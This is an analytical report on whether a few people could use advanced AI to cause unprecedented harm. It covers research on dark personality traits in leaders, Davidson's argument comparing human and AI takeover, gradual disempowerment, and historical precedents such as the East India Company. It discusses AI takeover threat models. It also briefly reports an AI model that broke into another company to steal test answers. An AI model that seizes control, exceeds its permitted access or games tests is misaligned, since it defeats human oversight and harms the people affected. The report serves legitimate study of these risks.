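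The weakest step in Lewis's argument is the claim that people who explain conscience will lose it. A mother who learns which hormones made her love her child doesn't stop loving him. Hume traced morality to feelings such as sympathy and still condemned cruelty. Lewis would answer that sympathy is then only one impulse among many, and prevails only when it is the strongest. But people who believe in the Tao also do wrong when another motive is stronger. The novelist Ayn Rand objected, in margin notes on the book reproduced by Lewisiana, that Lewis equated being human with keeping to tradition. Her objection is partly unfair, because Lewis allowed people to reform a tradition from within.

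Lewis also doubted that history offers one example of a man who stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it kindly. This is hard to test, because a ruler who behaved kindly would look as if he had never left traditional morality. Lewis describes convincingly how an amoral ruler might behave, but he doesn't show that people with enormous power are likely to be amoral, which depends on who gets power and how it changes them.

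### Who gets power

Althaus and Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that malevolent people often gain power. They define malevolence as high levels of "dark" personality traits. The three that psychologists usually study, known as the dark triad, are narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation) and psychopathy (a lack of remorse and empathy). Some add sadism as a fourth. Psychopathy is the closest of these to amorality, since sadism includes a motive for harm that amorality lacks.

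They argue that malevolent people often rise to power, that malevolent dictators were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that advanced technology could let such people do permanent damage. Malevolent leaders could also do harm indirectly, such as by worsening international conflicts.

The best evidence on how people rise to power comes from ordinary workplaces, and it gives the argument only weak support. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé analyzed 92 studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but found no evidence that psychopaths fill executive suites (Iowa State University, 2018). The link was weak among men and largely absent among women, according to the abstract that Medical Brief reprints. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders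 because they tend to be extraverted, but were no better at leading.

The psychologist Cameron Anderson and his colleagues measured how selfish, aggressive and manipulative people were before they started work, and how much power they had about 14 years later. *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)* (2020) reports that such people had no advantage in gaining power. Their aggression helped them, but their lack of generosity cancelled the benefit. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly apply to electoral politics, though he suspected that unpleasant politicians also struggle to keep allies.

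Politicians rarely take personality tests, so researchers usually ask other people to rate them. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians. Eighty percent used ratings by experts or lay people, and only seven involved the politicians themselves. The results were mixed. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) used experts' descriptions of 42 American presidents to estimate their psychopathic traits. Bolder presidents tended to handle crises and Congress better, but other psychopathic traits were associated with tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates.

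In *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), the political scientists Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump, with 143 other candidates. The autocrats scored higher on all three dark traits. But on average only about six scholars rated each candidate, after watching him campaign and, in some cases, govern. If scholars call a man ruthless because he jailed his opponents, their ratings can't explain why he jailed them. Political sympathies also affect such judgements. After the 2016 American election, Trump's voters saw strong psychopathic tendencies in Hillary Clinton and few in him, and Clinton's voters saw the reverse.

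Even a weak link between dark traits and success could matter at the very top. Suppose that a dark trait and whatever gets people to the top both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *r* between them. The average level of the trait among those who get there is then

*r* × *z*

where *z* is how far above average they are in whatever got them there. For people who are one in a million, *z* is about 5 standard deviations.

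| Correlation | Leaders' average level of the trait | Leaders in the top 1 percent for the trait | Number among 200 leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average | 1 percent | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 standard deviations above | 3 percent | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 standard deviations above | 19 percent | 38 |

The workplace studies fit the middle row better than the bottom one. But even if leaders were no different from anyone else, a group of 200 would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one person in the top 1 percent. Althaus and Baumann's worry therefore depends on how much harm one malevolent leader could do before the others stopped him, not on whether most leaders are malevolent.

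### What power does to people

Power might also make ordinary people worse. The most famous evidence is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. Philip Zimbardo assigned 24 male students to be guards or prisoners, and stopped the experiment after six days because some guards had become abusive. But Thibault Le Texier, who studied the archives, showed in 2019 that the experimenters had coached the guards to be harsh. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study with 15 men for the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

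Smaller experiments have had similar trouble. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to remember having power over someone, or someone having power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their foreheads. A third of those who remembered having power drew it so that it looked right to them but backwards to everyone else, compared with 12 percent of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. But when 20 universities repeated another experiment from the same paper with more than 2,500 students, they found no effect.

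Studies that give people real power over money are more convincing. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders raise their own pay by reducing their group's total. In an experiment with 478 participants, leaders took more when they had more followers and more options. In a second experiment with 240 participants, honest people took less at first, but their honesty did not stop them from taking more over time.

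Power may also bring out tendencies people already have. *Out of Control!?* cites research in which people with power behaved worse when thinking about themselves than when thinking about their relationships. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than having power did, and suggests that corruption is common at the top partly because dominant people compete to get there. Filling positions by rotation should weaken that effect.

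Nobody in these studies had the power to kill, or kept their power for decades. The results justify some suspicion of anyone with unchecked power, including people who were decent when they got it, but they can't show how much worse such a person would become.

### Believers

Many of the worst killers were not amoral. Althaus himself argues this in a later essay with several co-authors, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. The essay defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means. It attributes 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatics and 16 percent to people with other motives. Fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. The exceptions were the First World War and Leopold II's rule in the Congo, where the main motive was greed.

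These percentages depend on many debatable classifications, and the essay excludes famines that its authors consider accidental. But historians who have studied the three most notorious rulers mostly agree that these men believed in their causes. Alan Bullock's 1952 biography called Hitler "an opportunist entirely without principle". Eberhard Jäckel later showed that Hitler had had two aims since the 1920s, to get rid of the Jews and to conquer land in the east, and Bullock changed his mind. An opportunist would hardly have murdered Jewish workers whom his war industry needed. When the journalist Ron Rosenbaum asked the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper whether Hitler knew he was doing wrong, Trevor-Roper replied that Hitler was "convinced of his own rectitude".

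Stalin's biographer Stephen Kotkin concluded that Stalin and his circle really were communists, because he found that they talked in private much as they did in public. Many people once saw Stalin as a cynic who used Marxism as a cover.

Mao is the best candidate for an amoral ruler. As a student he wrote in the margins of a book on ethics that people like him had a duty only to themselves. Jung Chang and Jon Halliday emphasized this in *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005), which portrays him as interested only in power. Many China specialists thought Chang and Halliday had used their evidence selectively, and notes Mao wrote in his twenties reveal little about how he governed in his sixties. The sociologist Andrew Walder argues in *China Under Mao* (2015) that Mao did so much damage because he clung to a crude version of Stalin's ideas.

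Still, a ruler can have firm beliefs and very little conscience. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, leaders of fanatical movements almost always had strong dark traits, and a cause gave them millions of devoted followers. One reader of the essay objected that confident people who think of themselves as rational can be just as dangerous. His example was the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western governments encouraged in the name of freedom.

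People who believed in a cause may have dominated past atrocities partly because rulers needed helpers, and a cause that made killing seem right was very useful for recruiting them. A purely selfish ruler could recruit only with money and fear. If AI did the work, he would not need a cause, and a passing impulse of the kind Lewis described could be enough. The historical pattern is therefore weaker evidence about a future in which AI replaces the helpers.

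But a believer could also do things that an amoral ruler who wanted only comfort and obedience would have no reason to do, such as punish people forever. The essay's survey put three questions about eternal punishment to 1,084 people in several countries. Among Americans, Britons and Pakistanis, 11 to 14 percent wanted humanity to build an everlasting hell for the wicked if there turned out not to be one, chose "forever" again when asked how long such people should suffer, and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent gave all three answers. Saying so in a survey is easy, though, and few of these people would probably build a hell if they could.

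### Officials who do not think

Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) reports on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She saw a careerist who spoke in clichés, not the monster she had expected. She thought he could not see anything from another person's point of view, and coined the phrase "the banality of evil" to describe the evil such people do.

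Arendt's critics have largely won the argument about Eichmann himself, who was at least partly performing when he appeared in court as a dull bureaucrat. The historian David Cesarani showed that Eichmann became a committed antisemite during his career. Bettina Stangneth studied long interviews he gave in Argentina in 1957, of which Arendt had seen only excerpts. In them Eichmann said he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted.

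Arendt's idea fits other people better. The historian Raul Hilberg found that German railway officials charged the SS the third-class group fare for Jews on the trains to the camps, with children at half price. Many of these officials had no particular wish to kill anyone, and their work was much the same as usual. If AI took over such work, the officials' thoughtlessness would no longer matter, but their leaders' would matter more, because a president or company head could approve a plan from a one-page summary without ever meeting anyone who had worked out what it would do to its victims.

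### Harm that nobody chose

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues, describes a catastrophe that could happen without malice or a seizure of power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, companies and countries that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to shape its laws. People could gradually lose influence until they could no longer protect even their basic needs.

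Suppose firms that keep people in charge start with 90 percent of an economy and grow 3 percent a year, while the rest automate everything and grow 10 percent. The careful firms' share would fall to 56 percent after 30 years and 15 percent after 60, even if none of their leaders changed their minds. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, Duvenaud describes how pressure for growth could also shape culture, and why aligning AI with humanity might become unpopular.

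The outcome is not inevitable. Governments banned child labour even though it was profitable, and voters could demand similar limits on AI while they still have influence. Countries would have to agree on these limits, because any that adopted them alone could fall behind. The leaders of powerful companies and states could help or obstruct an agreement, so their character would still matter. But if gradual disempowerment leaves nobody really in control, a few people don't have unprecedented power, so evidence for it partly counts against this report's central claim.

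### A person or a machine

In Forethought's research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively argues that AI that escapes human control would be less dangerous than AI that obeys people with bad values. He reasons that evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers train AI to be kind and honest and can monitor it far more closely. AI also seems less likely to be sadistic or vengeful, and a person who seizes control of the world would probably have unusually strong dark traits.

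Davidson acknowledges the objection that the comparison is between people who would seize power and AIs that would, and that such an AI would be one whose training had gone wrong. Nobody knows how much AI systems' values will vary, so the worst AI's values could be far worse than the worst person's.

A numerical example can illustrate the objection, though the figures have to be invented. Suppose people's values score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems' values are better on average, scoring 1, but have a standard deviation of 3. If every person and AI system scoring below −2 seizes power and no others do, the average person who takes over scores −2.4 and the average AI that does so scores −3.6, which is worse even though AI systems in general have better values. But Davidson thinks willingness to seize power depends less on how good someone's goals are than on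 how much they respect laws and other people's freedom. The table shows how the result changes as the link between bad values and willingness to seize power gets weaker, if the same share of people and AI systems take over each time.

| Correlation between bad values and willingness to seize power | Average person who takes over | Average AI that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
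| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

Davidson in effect believes the link is weak for AI and strong for people. If he is right, takeover by a person is clearly worse than takeover by AI, but there is little evidence for either belief.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several readers also doubted that today's polite AI systems reveal much about future ones, which developers will increasingly train by rewarding results. Davidson accepts in his note that such training could produce drives with little value to people. The OpenAI model that broke into another company to steal test answers in July 2026 acted without malice, but it did not show good character.

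The most serious objection, raised by one reader, is that almost no competent person wants everyone dead, because most of what people want beyond food and comfort involves other people. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs some people alive, whereas an AI with strange goals might have no use for them. Another reader replied that this has never been tested, because rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. If Hitler could have replaced anyone with something he preferred, the reader argued, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. AI companions might also satisfy a dictator's wish for company.

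The extinction objection is stronger than that reply. Historical rulers who had far more power than they needed to survive usually wanted bigger courts, bigger crowds and more subjects. Survivors' descendants might also recover their freedom. AI takeover therefore seems more likely than human takeover to end in extinction, and less likely to end in deliberate cruelty. Someone who thinks permanent torture is worse than extinction could reasonably fear human takeover more, and Davidson's argument is most persuasive to them.

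### What the word adds

As long as rulers need their subjects or fear revenge, an amoral ruler who thinks ahead will often behave much like a decent one. If AI removed those reasons for restraint, a ruler's conscience would be the main protection left for everyone else, so it would matter more as AI improved.

Moral convictions protect other people only if they are the right convictions. A test that excluded everyone without moral convictions would not have excluded Hitler, or perhaps Stalin. Without the word "amoral", the claim is that a few people could use AI to cause unprecedented destruction, whether from belief, indifference, fear or carelessness. That claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, and it covers most of the people who have caused destruction on a large scale.

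Choosing a good person to control AI protects everyone else only until that person dies, loses the job or changes. If control passes from one person to another, and each successor has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of the first five successors will be dangerous.

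## Do historians and political theorists think today's AI elite is without precedent?

Historians and political theorists disagree about whether the people who control AI hold a new kind of power, though less than their book titles suggest. Most describe a new mixture of old powers. Few discuss mass killing, and there history weakens the claim that today's company heads are unique. One eighteenth-century company had an army, taxed at least 20 million people and helped to starve a great many of them.

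### Government by machine

The Harvard historian Jill Lepore thinks liberal democracy is giving way to what she calls the artificial state. In NSPR's interview *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book* (2026), she defined it as "government by machine instead of government by consent". Corporations own the places where people discuss politics, and they are taking over much of what nation states do. Shelf Awareness' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), a review of her book of the same name, quotes her describing those responsible as a "very small number of staggeringly powerful twenty-first-century merchant princes".

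Lepore doesn't object to government technology in itself. American officials have used tabulating machines for the census since the late nineteenth century and have issued Social Security numbers since the 1930s. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she dates the change to the start of this century, when Silicon Valley's libertarians began to shape the internet. The result, she says, was a few corporations whose leaders "see themselves as above the nation-state". She thinks most of this happened by accident.

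Lepore thinks the main change is who owns the machines. *Rule by automation* (Szalai, 2026) explains that she sees the underlying dynamics as very old. In her account, monarchs claimed to rule by divine mystery, and republics replaced mystery with facts that citizens could discuss. The artificial state brings the mystery back because it relies on predictions that only machines can make. Szalai finds Lepore's picture of democracy sentimental, since few people rushing to vote after a badly paid shift find democracy romantic.

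Lepore's evidence concerns elections, public debate and the decline of democracy in the age of social media, and only one of her themes bears directly on destruction. Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* reports that she took from Hannah Arendt the idea that totalitarianism and automation both make human beings superfluous. A ruler has one less reason to keep people alive if he doesn't need them, but Lepore does not show that the owners of today's machines could kill anyone.

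### Everything in one place

Harari's argument is about dictators more than companies. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, a 2018 essay in The Atlantic, he described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of handling information. Democracies spread it among many people and institutions, while the Soviet Union sent it to Moscow, where nobody could process it fast enough to run an economy well. AI usually improves with more data, so Harari argued that dictatorships' urge to gather all information in one place "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century". For example, a government that forced a billion people to hand over their DNA and medical records could get ahead of countries that protect privacy.

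If he is right, AI removes a weakness that every earlier tyrant had. But Soviet planners suffered from false information as well as from too much of it, and a central computer that received the false harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward would have made the same mistakes. In *Nexus*, Harari himself raises another difficulty with the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control the news that reached him. For several years Sejanus largely ran Rome. A dictator who gets all his information from one AI system gives the same opportunity to that system or, as Gunitsky and Schneier argue, to its engineers.

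### Lords or capitalists?

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, makes the boldest claim of novelty. His *Technofeudalism* (2023) argues that a new kind of capital has killed capitalism, and *Technofeudalism and the Future of Capitalism* (Varoufakis, 2026) restates the argument for an audience of fellow Marxists. He distinguishes ordinary capital, machines that make things to sell, from "cloud capital", networked machines that change what people do. For example, Amazon's Alexa learns a customer's tastes, gains his trust and recommends a bicycle, and Amazon keeps up to 40 percent of the price without having made anything.

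Varoufakis argues that Amazon is not a market, because buyers and sellers can meet there only when its algorithm matches them. He compares it to Gosplan, the Soviet planning ministry, but owned by one man. The claim about ownership is an exaggeration, since Jeff Bezos holds less than a tenth of the shares. More importantly, Varoufakis argues that capitalism had kept political, industrial and financial power partly separate, and that the owners of cloud capital are reuniting them. In his polemical essay *Palantir and the New Order* (2026), he calls the ideology that he thinks justifies this "techlordism". Much of the essay is a satirical paraphrase of a post by the defence software company Palantir, so it is poor evidence of what the company believes.

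The technology critic Evgeny Morozov thinks today's economy is still capitalist. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, he calls the fashion for feudal language "a testament to intellectual weakness". He points out that people use the word "feudalism" to mean different things. For many Marxists, it was an economic system in which lords took the peasants' surplus by force or the threat of it, whereas capitalists obtain a surplus because workers must sell their labour to live. Most other historians define feudalism by arbitrary private power that no state restrained. Morozov suggests choosing one such feature and checking whether it has returned. Finding it would support only the weaker but clearer claim that society had become more feudal in that respect.

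Morozov also thinks that plunder and political privilege have always been part of capitalism, so finding them in Silicon Valley doesn't prove that capitalism is over. He and Varoufakis disagree about what Google makes. Morozov considers it an ordinary capitalist firm that invests heavily to produce search results. Varoufakis replies that Google doesn't sell search results to the people who use them, so they are not commodities in Marx's sense. Varoufakis concedes that whether this is a break with capitalism is "a matter of judgement, not calculation".

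The second definition of feudalism is the useful one for judging destructive power, and today's companies don't meet it. Amazon, for example, lacks the armed men and private court that a medieval lord had. Jodi Dean, one of the theorists Morozov attacked, replied in New Left Review's *Same as It Ever Was* that feudal comparisons help us notice that capitalism may be turning into something else. Morozov has since moved slightly closer to her view. In The Ideas Letter's *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley*, he writes that familiar categories such as elites and oligarchs "falter before this new species", whose investments also serve to advance its philosophy.

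### The same old oligarchs

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters argues that great wealth has worked in much the same way since antiquity. In *Oligarchy* (2011) he defines oligarchs as people who can use enormous personal fortunes to defend those fortunes. He sorts oligarchies by whether the rich are armed, whether they rule directly, and whether they rule alone or together. Medieval warlords did their own fighting, Roman senators governed as a group, and Suharto dominated Indonesia's other oligarchs and protected their property. In the United States the law protects property, so the rich have given up private armies and spend their money on lawyers and lobbyists who keep their taxes down.

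By this account, an AI billionaire who funds election campaigns is a familiar figure. One who commanded armed machines would have regained the armed force that American oligarchs gave up, and would resemble a warlord more than anything new. *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025) argues that oligarchs ordinarily influence a state to protect their own enrichment, but that American tech oligarchs are trying to rebuild public administration and finance to control both more directly.

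Robert Michels went further than Winters and argued that a few people end up in charge of every large organisation. He studied the German Social Democrats, who were committed to equality, and concluded in *Political Parties* (1911) that even they could not avoid this. A big party needs full-time leaders, who acquire skills that ordinary members lack, control the party's money and newspapers, and become very hard to remove. If this "iron law of oligarchy" holds, a small group would control AI even if a ministry or an international agency owned it. But in the 1950s Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues found an exception, an American printers' union in which elections regularly moved power between two parties.

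The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more hopeful. Their *Power and Progress* (2023) covers a thousand years of technology and finds that most people gained from it only when they had enough power to demand a share. British workers' real wages barely rose in the first decades of the industrial revolution, but grew much more once workers had unions and the vote.

They also tell the story of Ferdinand de Lesseps, which deserves more attention from people worried about company heads. Lesseps became a hero when he opened the Suez Canal in 1869. He then used his fame to raise money for a sea-level canal through Panama, although some engineers warned that it would not work. About 22,000 people died there in the 1880s, mostly of yellow fever and malaria, before his company collapsed. Lesseps had no army and wished nobody harm, but investors and governments believed him because of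 his reputation. Several heads of AI companies now have a similar reputation.

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan think that fear of extinction draws attention away from this kind of power. In May 2023 the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The three researchers replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest dangers have come "from the people who control the technology" and use it to gain wealth and power. They added that the rules the signatories wanted could strengthen the signatories' companies.

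This is a good reason to ask who would benefit from a proposed rule, but it is little evidence of how likely extinction is. It also applies mainly to fears of AI that escapes human control. People who fear that a few humans will misuse AI agree with Lazar and his colleagues about where the danger comes from and disagree only about how bad it could get.

### Ford and Musk

The historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff place Elon Musk in a long line of American industrialists who did business with the state. Their *Muskism as Fordism* compares his methods with Henry Ford's. "Fordism" was the twentieth-century arrangement in which factories mass-produced goods and paid workers enough to buy them. Slobodian and Tarnoff argue that Musk offers workers no such bargain. He sells governments the means to act as governments, which the two writers call "sovereignty as a service".

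The dependence is real, but it has precedents. Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026) notes that SpaceX carried out 95 percent of American orbital launches in 2025 and more than half of the world's, and that its Starlink satellites make up over 70 percent of those in orbit. Slobodian's closest comparison is with the railway barons. The US government let them build across the West in return for troop transport and a growing tax base.

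Even so, in a June interview with the comedian Jon Stewart (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), he described a "historically unprecedented concentration of power in individuals", far greater than Ford's. He said this was hard to accept, because he had learned to distrust histories in which great men shape the world as they wish. He noted that Musk can speak directly to 250 million people and move share prices within seconds.

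Slobodian's other evidence is less convincing. He expected Musk to keep 85 percent of the votes needed to remove him as head of SpaceX after it sold shares to the public. But Ford's company sold no shares to the public in his lifetime, so Musk has only recovered the control Ford had, while using other people's money. Slobodian also mentions Musk's refusal to provide Starlink service for a Ukrainian push towards Crimea. Musk has said he declined to extend coverage there and did not cut it off. Either way, one businessman affected a military operation, though he did so by withholding a service from an army that still had its own weapons.

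### A company that had an army

None of today's companies has come close to the power of the English East India Company. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade in Asia, and for a century and a half it was mainly a trading firm with some armed guards. In June 1757, at the battle of Plassey, its commander Robert Clive led about 3,000 men against the nawab of Bengal's army of perhaps 50,000. Clive had already made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals, who held his troops back during the battle. The Company then made Mir Jafar the next nawab.

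In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected a surplus of about £1.65 million a year, or around 15 percent of the British government's own revenue. The Company then used Indian taxes to pay the soldiers who enforced their collection. Its army grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to 67,000 in 1778 and more than 150,000 by 1805, most of them Indian. Yet William Dalrymple notes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that after its first century in business the Company had only 35 permanent staff at its London head office.

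The rains failed in Bengal in 1768 and 1769, and by 1770 huge numbers of people were starving. The Company went on collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that it had collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, and explained that officials had "violently" kept it up to its former level. Some of the Company's employees and their agents also bought rice and resold it at a large profit, though historians dispute how much this added to the shortage.

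Hastings thought at least a third of the population had died, which would be about 10 million people. The historian Rajat Datta puts the toll nearer 1.2 million. If 30,000 to 40,000 soldiers, officials and tax collectors took part, there were 30 to 330 deaths per participant, which is within the range for Leopold's Congo. The shareholders wanted their dividends and were six months away by sea, but nobody in London had planned a famine.

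Parliament acted only when the Company ran out of money and, after a banking crisis in 1772, asked the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the following year, and in return limited its dividends and put a governor-general and council in charge of Bengal. An act of 1784 gave a board of ministers control over the Company's political decisions. The Company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial role in 1833. Many members of Parliament owned its shares, which helps explain why Parliament took so long.

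Slobodian suspects that SpaceX sold shares to the public partly to become too important for the government to let it fail. The East India Company was that important, and the British government took away much of its independence when it rescued the company.

The East India Company's rule ended after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the British Crown took over its territories the next year. AI companies have no soldiers and no subjects to tax, so for now they are much weaker than the Company was. But a company with an army of obedient machines would not have to worry about a mutiny.

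### Rockefeller's fortune and Musk's

John D. Rockefeller is the usual benchmark for private wealth. His company, Standard Oil, refined about 90 percent of American oil around 1880. The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, but investors valued the pieces more highly than the whole, and by 1913 he was worth about $900 million. That was about 2.3 percent of American output that year, which was around $39 billion.

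Slobodian expected the SpaceX share sale to raise Musk's fortune to about $1 trillion. That would equal 3.1 percent of an American economy of about $32 trillion, and any fortune above about $740 billion would be a larger share of the economy than Rockefeller's was. However, Americans own far more wealth relative to their annual output than they did in Rockefeller's time. As a share of all household wealth, the two fortunes are roughly equal, at between 0.5 and 0.7 percent. Almost all of Musk's fortune is in shares of his own companies, and he has said he would go bankrupt if Tesla and SpaceX did.

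Rockefeller's money gave him influence over politicians, newspapers and universities, but not the ability to kill on a large scale. The worst violence linked to his family's businesses happened in April 1914, when Colorado militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow. About 20 people died, 11 of them children. The East India Company's shareholders were much poorer than Rockefeller, but their company did far more harm because it had soldiers and could collect taxes.

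### Can states still overrule AI companies?

The urban theorist Joel Kotkin claims in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026) that the biggest technology companies are more powerful than any state apart from China. He says that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada, but this compares a company's market value, which reflects all the profits investors expect it to make in future, with what a country produces in a year. The Italian government takes in more than twice as much money a year as Apple, and it has an army and a police force. Kotkin also quotes a former business leader who says that technology executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees", which seems at odds with his claim about their power.

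Two clashes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 are a better test. The first was over a military contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the armed forces from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The department said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic answered that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do.

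On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department that night. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

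The second clash was the June export-control order, after which Anthropic had to shut off its two most advanced models. If Anthropic were more powerful than every state except China, it could have ignored the order.

The American government can therefore stop an AI company quickly, but it has more trouble forcing one to act and can't easily give up AI companies altogether. Trump gave the armed forces six months to stop using Claude. Slobodian and Tarnoff told Public Seminar (2026) that software from companies such as Palantir and Anthropic had helped the United States choose targets quickly in its war on Iran. They borrow the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's distinction between a state's legal right to decide and its practical ability to carry out its decisions. Washington still has that legal right, but it increasingly relies on companies for the practical ability.

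The government could rent AI from OpenAI when Anthropic refused, so competition between companies protected it as much as the law did. That protection would disappear if one company gained the kind of lead Cotra describes. Officials also need to know what models a company has. British ministers in the 1770s learned about events in Bengal months late, often from the East India Company's employees, and officials today depend heavily on AI companies for information about unreleased models.

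States have escaped such dependence before. In the financial panic of 1907, the US government had no central bank and relied on the banker J. P. Morgan to organise the rescue. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later. Slobodian and Tarnoff point to a small current example in New York City, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani has begun cancelling contracts with outside IT consultants and bringing the work back in-house.

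This may not reassure someone who fears destruction. In the contract dispute, the company wanted more limits on the use of AI than the government did. By Lepore's standard, elected leaders were right to insist that the decision was theirs. But a supplier who can refuse is also a check on a president, as is an officer who questions a launch order. When the state overrules an AI company, power over its AI passes to people who already have an army and nuclear weapons.

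### How to test the word "unprecedented"

Historians have no standard test for novelty, but they have rules for catching the most common mistakes. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials to list the similarities and differences between two cases before relying on a comparison, and to separate what they knew from what they presumed. Governments came to depend on both the East India Company and today's AI companies, and knew too little about either. But the Company was deadly because it had armed force and the power to tax, which AI companies lack.

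A historian should also choose the measure before looking at the result. Suppose a new elite is really no different from 19 earlier ones. It has a one in 20 chance of holding the record on any single measure. If someone compares all 20 elites on ten unrelated measures, the chance that the newest holds at least one record is

1 − (19/20)¹⁰ = 40 percent

Almost any elite is unprecedented in some way. Economies and populations grow, so records in dollars or in numbers of people reached are broken all the time. Shares of output or population are safer measures, although the comparison of Rockefeller with Musk shows that the answer can depend on which share is used.

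David Hackett Fischer's *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) warns against assuming that two things alike in one respect must be alike in others. Musk may resemble a baron in one way, for example, but not in others. People also tend to overrate the importance of recent events. Lepore recalls that reporters greeted Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, as a step towards "escape from the prison of the Earth", but nearly seventy years later almost everyone still lives on Earth.

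Waiting for hindsight can mean understanding a change only as it ends. Slobodian and Tarnoff note that a German economist named Fordism in 1926, but that the French theorists who explained it best began to publish only in 1976, when it was already breaking down. Varoufakis replies that Adam Smith recognised commercial society in the 1770s, when the feudal part of the British economy was still larger. He is right that a great change can start small, but people remember Smith because the change he described happened, and they have forgotten most of those who announced new ages that never came.

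The method is weakest for events that have not happened yet. Suppose historians examined 30 powerful private elites and found that none had killed as many people as the Great Leap Forward. If each had the same chance *p* of doing so, the probability that none did would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 percent only when *p* reaches about 10 percent. So even 30 such cases could not rule out a risk of nearly one in ten for the next elite. They would also be informative only if the next elite worked like the earlier ones, which people who fear AI deny.

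Historians can learn from the archives what limited earlier elites, such as soldiers who might rebel or a Parliament that might refuse a loan, but not whether those limits will survive AI. Lepore herself warns, in a book whose title predicts a fall, that "nobody should trust historians to make predictions".

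## How likely is it, and what would lower the odds?

Forecasts about AI are guesses, and one of the most explicit is in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus, published on 26 November 2026 in the newsletter of the research group Forethought. It gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

### Where the 23 percent comes from

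The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. To reach it, nonplus set out the main ways a small group could take control and gave each a probability. The numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, but about smaller questions.

Heads of government account for most of the 23 percent. In the two likeliest scenarios, an autocratic state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that depend on a company head alone add up to about 8 percent. nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because a government would probably notice one of its own companies growing too strong and could step in.

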